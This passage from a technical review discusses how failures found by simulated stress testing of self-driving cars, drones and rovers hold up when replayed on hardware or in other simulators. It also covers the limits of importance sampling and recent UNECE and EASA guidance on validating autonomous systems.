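Several groups have replayed simulated failures on hardware. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues ran a self-driving car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports flights of a six-rotor drone. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) covers a small rover that a neural network steers from camera images.

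Other studies checked whether failures in one simulator also occur in another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compares two commercial simulators on a pedestrian detection system, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) compares three on lane-keeping systems.

| System | Replayed in | Simulated failures that occurred again |
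|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Real car on a track | 5 of 8 runs (62.5%) |
| Drone | Real flights | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Rover | Real rover | 58 of 61 comparisons (95%) |
| Pedestrian detection | A second simulator | 212 of 236 (90%) |
| Lane keeping | Other simulators | 47% on average |

The rover's 95% is less impressive given that the real rover left its track in 72% of all comparisons, including those where the simulated one stayed on. When the simulation showed no failure, the real rover still failed in 28 of 59 comparisons (47%), so a clean simulation predicted success little better than a coin toss. Some of this may be due to the tracks, since the simulated one was a large oval with long straights and the real one was a U-shaped loop with tighter turns, which probably made the real rover fail more often regardless of what the simulator predicted. The study warns against treating a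 clean simulation as proof of safety.

Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 versions of a scene in which a car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in about 2% of the simulations. They then ran two of the unsafe versions four times each on a test track. Five of the eight runs were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the pedestrian dummy. With so few runs, the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

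The unsafe runs didn't all have the same cause. In one run, the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same test, the car detected him but kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Seeing the same outcome on the track therefore doesn't confirm that the cause was the same as in the simulation.

Of the 15 track runs that were meant to be safe, 14 were. In the other, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian. In simulation it had stayed 5.85 m away, farther than in one of the two versions that Fremont and colleagues had classed as robustly safe, so the simulated distance did not indicate the risk. They concluded that their simulator was useful for choosing track tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

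The drone study began with 11,160 simulated tests, of which 77 failed. The researchers reduced these to 11 kinds of failure, and the system's lead architect judged eight of them genuine. They tried six of the eight in flight and reproduced four. In one of the four, the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. Both failures that didn't recur involved the geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross, which suggests that the simulator models this feature poorly. The researchers didn't fly the remaining two genuine failures, one because they couldn't control the GPS signal and the other because it might have caused a crash, a risk that often makes the most dangerous failures the hardest to confirm on hardware.

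Replaying a failure in a second simulator is cheaper and safer than replaying it in the real world. When Sorokin and colleagues ran every test in several simulators during the search, the share of failures that didn't depend on the simulator rose from 47% to 70%. They assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect. But in the tests *SimVerity* (2026) reports on software agents that control a home, a second simulator never disagreed with the first, and only physical measurements revealed the errors they shared.

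None of these studies used adaptive stress testing to find the failures. The most likely failure may be harder to reproduce than the ones they tested, because it usually just barely crosses the failure threshold. In the ten-push example, the object ends at exactly 10, which is the threshold. If real pushes moved it 1% less than simulated ones, a replay would end at 9.9 and count as safe, but the failure probability would fall only from 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.0 × 10⁻⁴. A replay that ends safely is therefore weak evidence that the failure isn't real. It would be better to replay many variations of the path, some with slightly larger disturbances, and report how many fail.

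### Beside failure rates and proofs

A regulator deciding whether to approve a system usually wants to know how often it will fail. When failures are too rare to estimate this from random runs, importance sampling makes them frequent, then corrects the estimate by dividing each failure's weight by how many times more likely the sampler made it.

The weights are correct only on average, and an estimate can be badly wrong if the sampler rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the object in the ten-push example can also fail at −11, and the sampler draws pushes centred on +1. Only about one in 60 billion of its runs would end at −11 or beyond. In practice the tester would see none, and would get an estimate about 24% too low with no sign that anything was missing.

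A search can help by finding the failure at −11 first, so the tester can direct some of the samples there. As another safeguard, the tester can draw a fixed share of the runs, say 10%, from the ordinary disturbance model. No run can then have a weight above 10, and the estimate is no more likely to miss a common failure than ordinary random testing with a tenth as many runs.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a sampler of this kind in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Their agent controls the surrounding traffic and learns when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, and importance weights correct the resulting crash rate. Most moments in ordinary driving are uneventful and teach the agent almost nothing, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They tested a real car on a track among simulated vehicles,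 and report that their method speeds up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Unlike adaptive stress testing, the method is designed to estimate a rate, but it still depends on a model of how other drivers behave, which the researchers learned from records of real driving.

Real trials can correct a simulated failure rate, but only if the simulated results help predict real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated robot runs with a few that researchers repeat on the real robot. Where simulated results predicted real ones poorly, adding simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than one based on the real trials alone.

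Formal proofs are used to determine whether failure is possible at all in a mathematical model. Lee and colleagues note that some of these methods also produce a counterexample when a property doesn't hold. A search instead runs the actual program, so it can find failures that a simplified model leaves out. For example, a proof that two aircraft never receive contradictory instructions wouldn't cover the circular conflict between three aircraft.

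One failure refutes the claim that a system never fails in the simulator, as long as the disturbances that led to it are possible. This holds even if the solver was poor or the likelihoods were wrong.

For ACAS X, the Monte Carlo studies estimated the overall risk, and the searches showed what the remaining near collisions looked like. Lee and colleagues say that understanding this remaining risk was important for certification. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends using adaptive stress testing earlier, in simple simulations where each run takes little computation. The results help engineers improve the design before they move on to detailed simulation and hardware tests.

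### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems don't pose an unreasonable safety risk. The regulation centers on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It also provides for validated virtual test environments and for monitoring vehicles in service. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

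The rules leave manufacturers some freedom in how they test. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports his remarks and summarizes the draft guidance that accompanies the rules. The summary lists frameworks for judging the credibility of simulations as a topic but doesn't mention search methods.

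GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal of 10 June that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A useful record of such limits for a search would include the disturbance model, the variables the search couldn't set, and the results of any planted faults and hardware replays.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence in aviation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and should maintain the current level of safety while allowing innovation. Its statement of objectives doesn't mention simulation or search.
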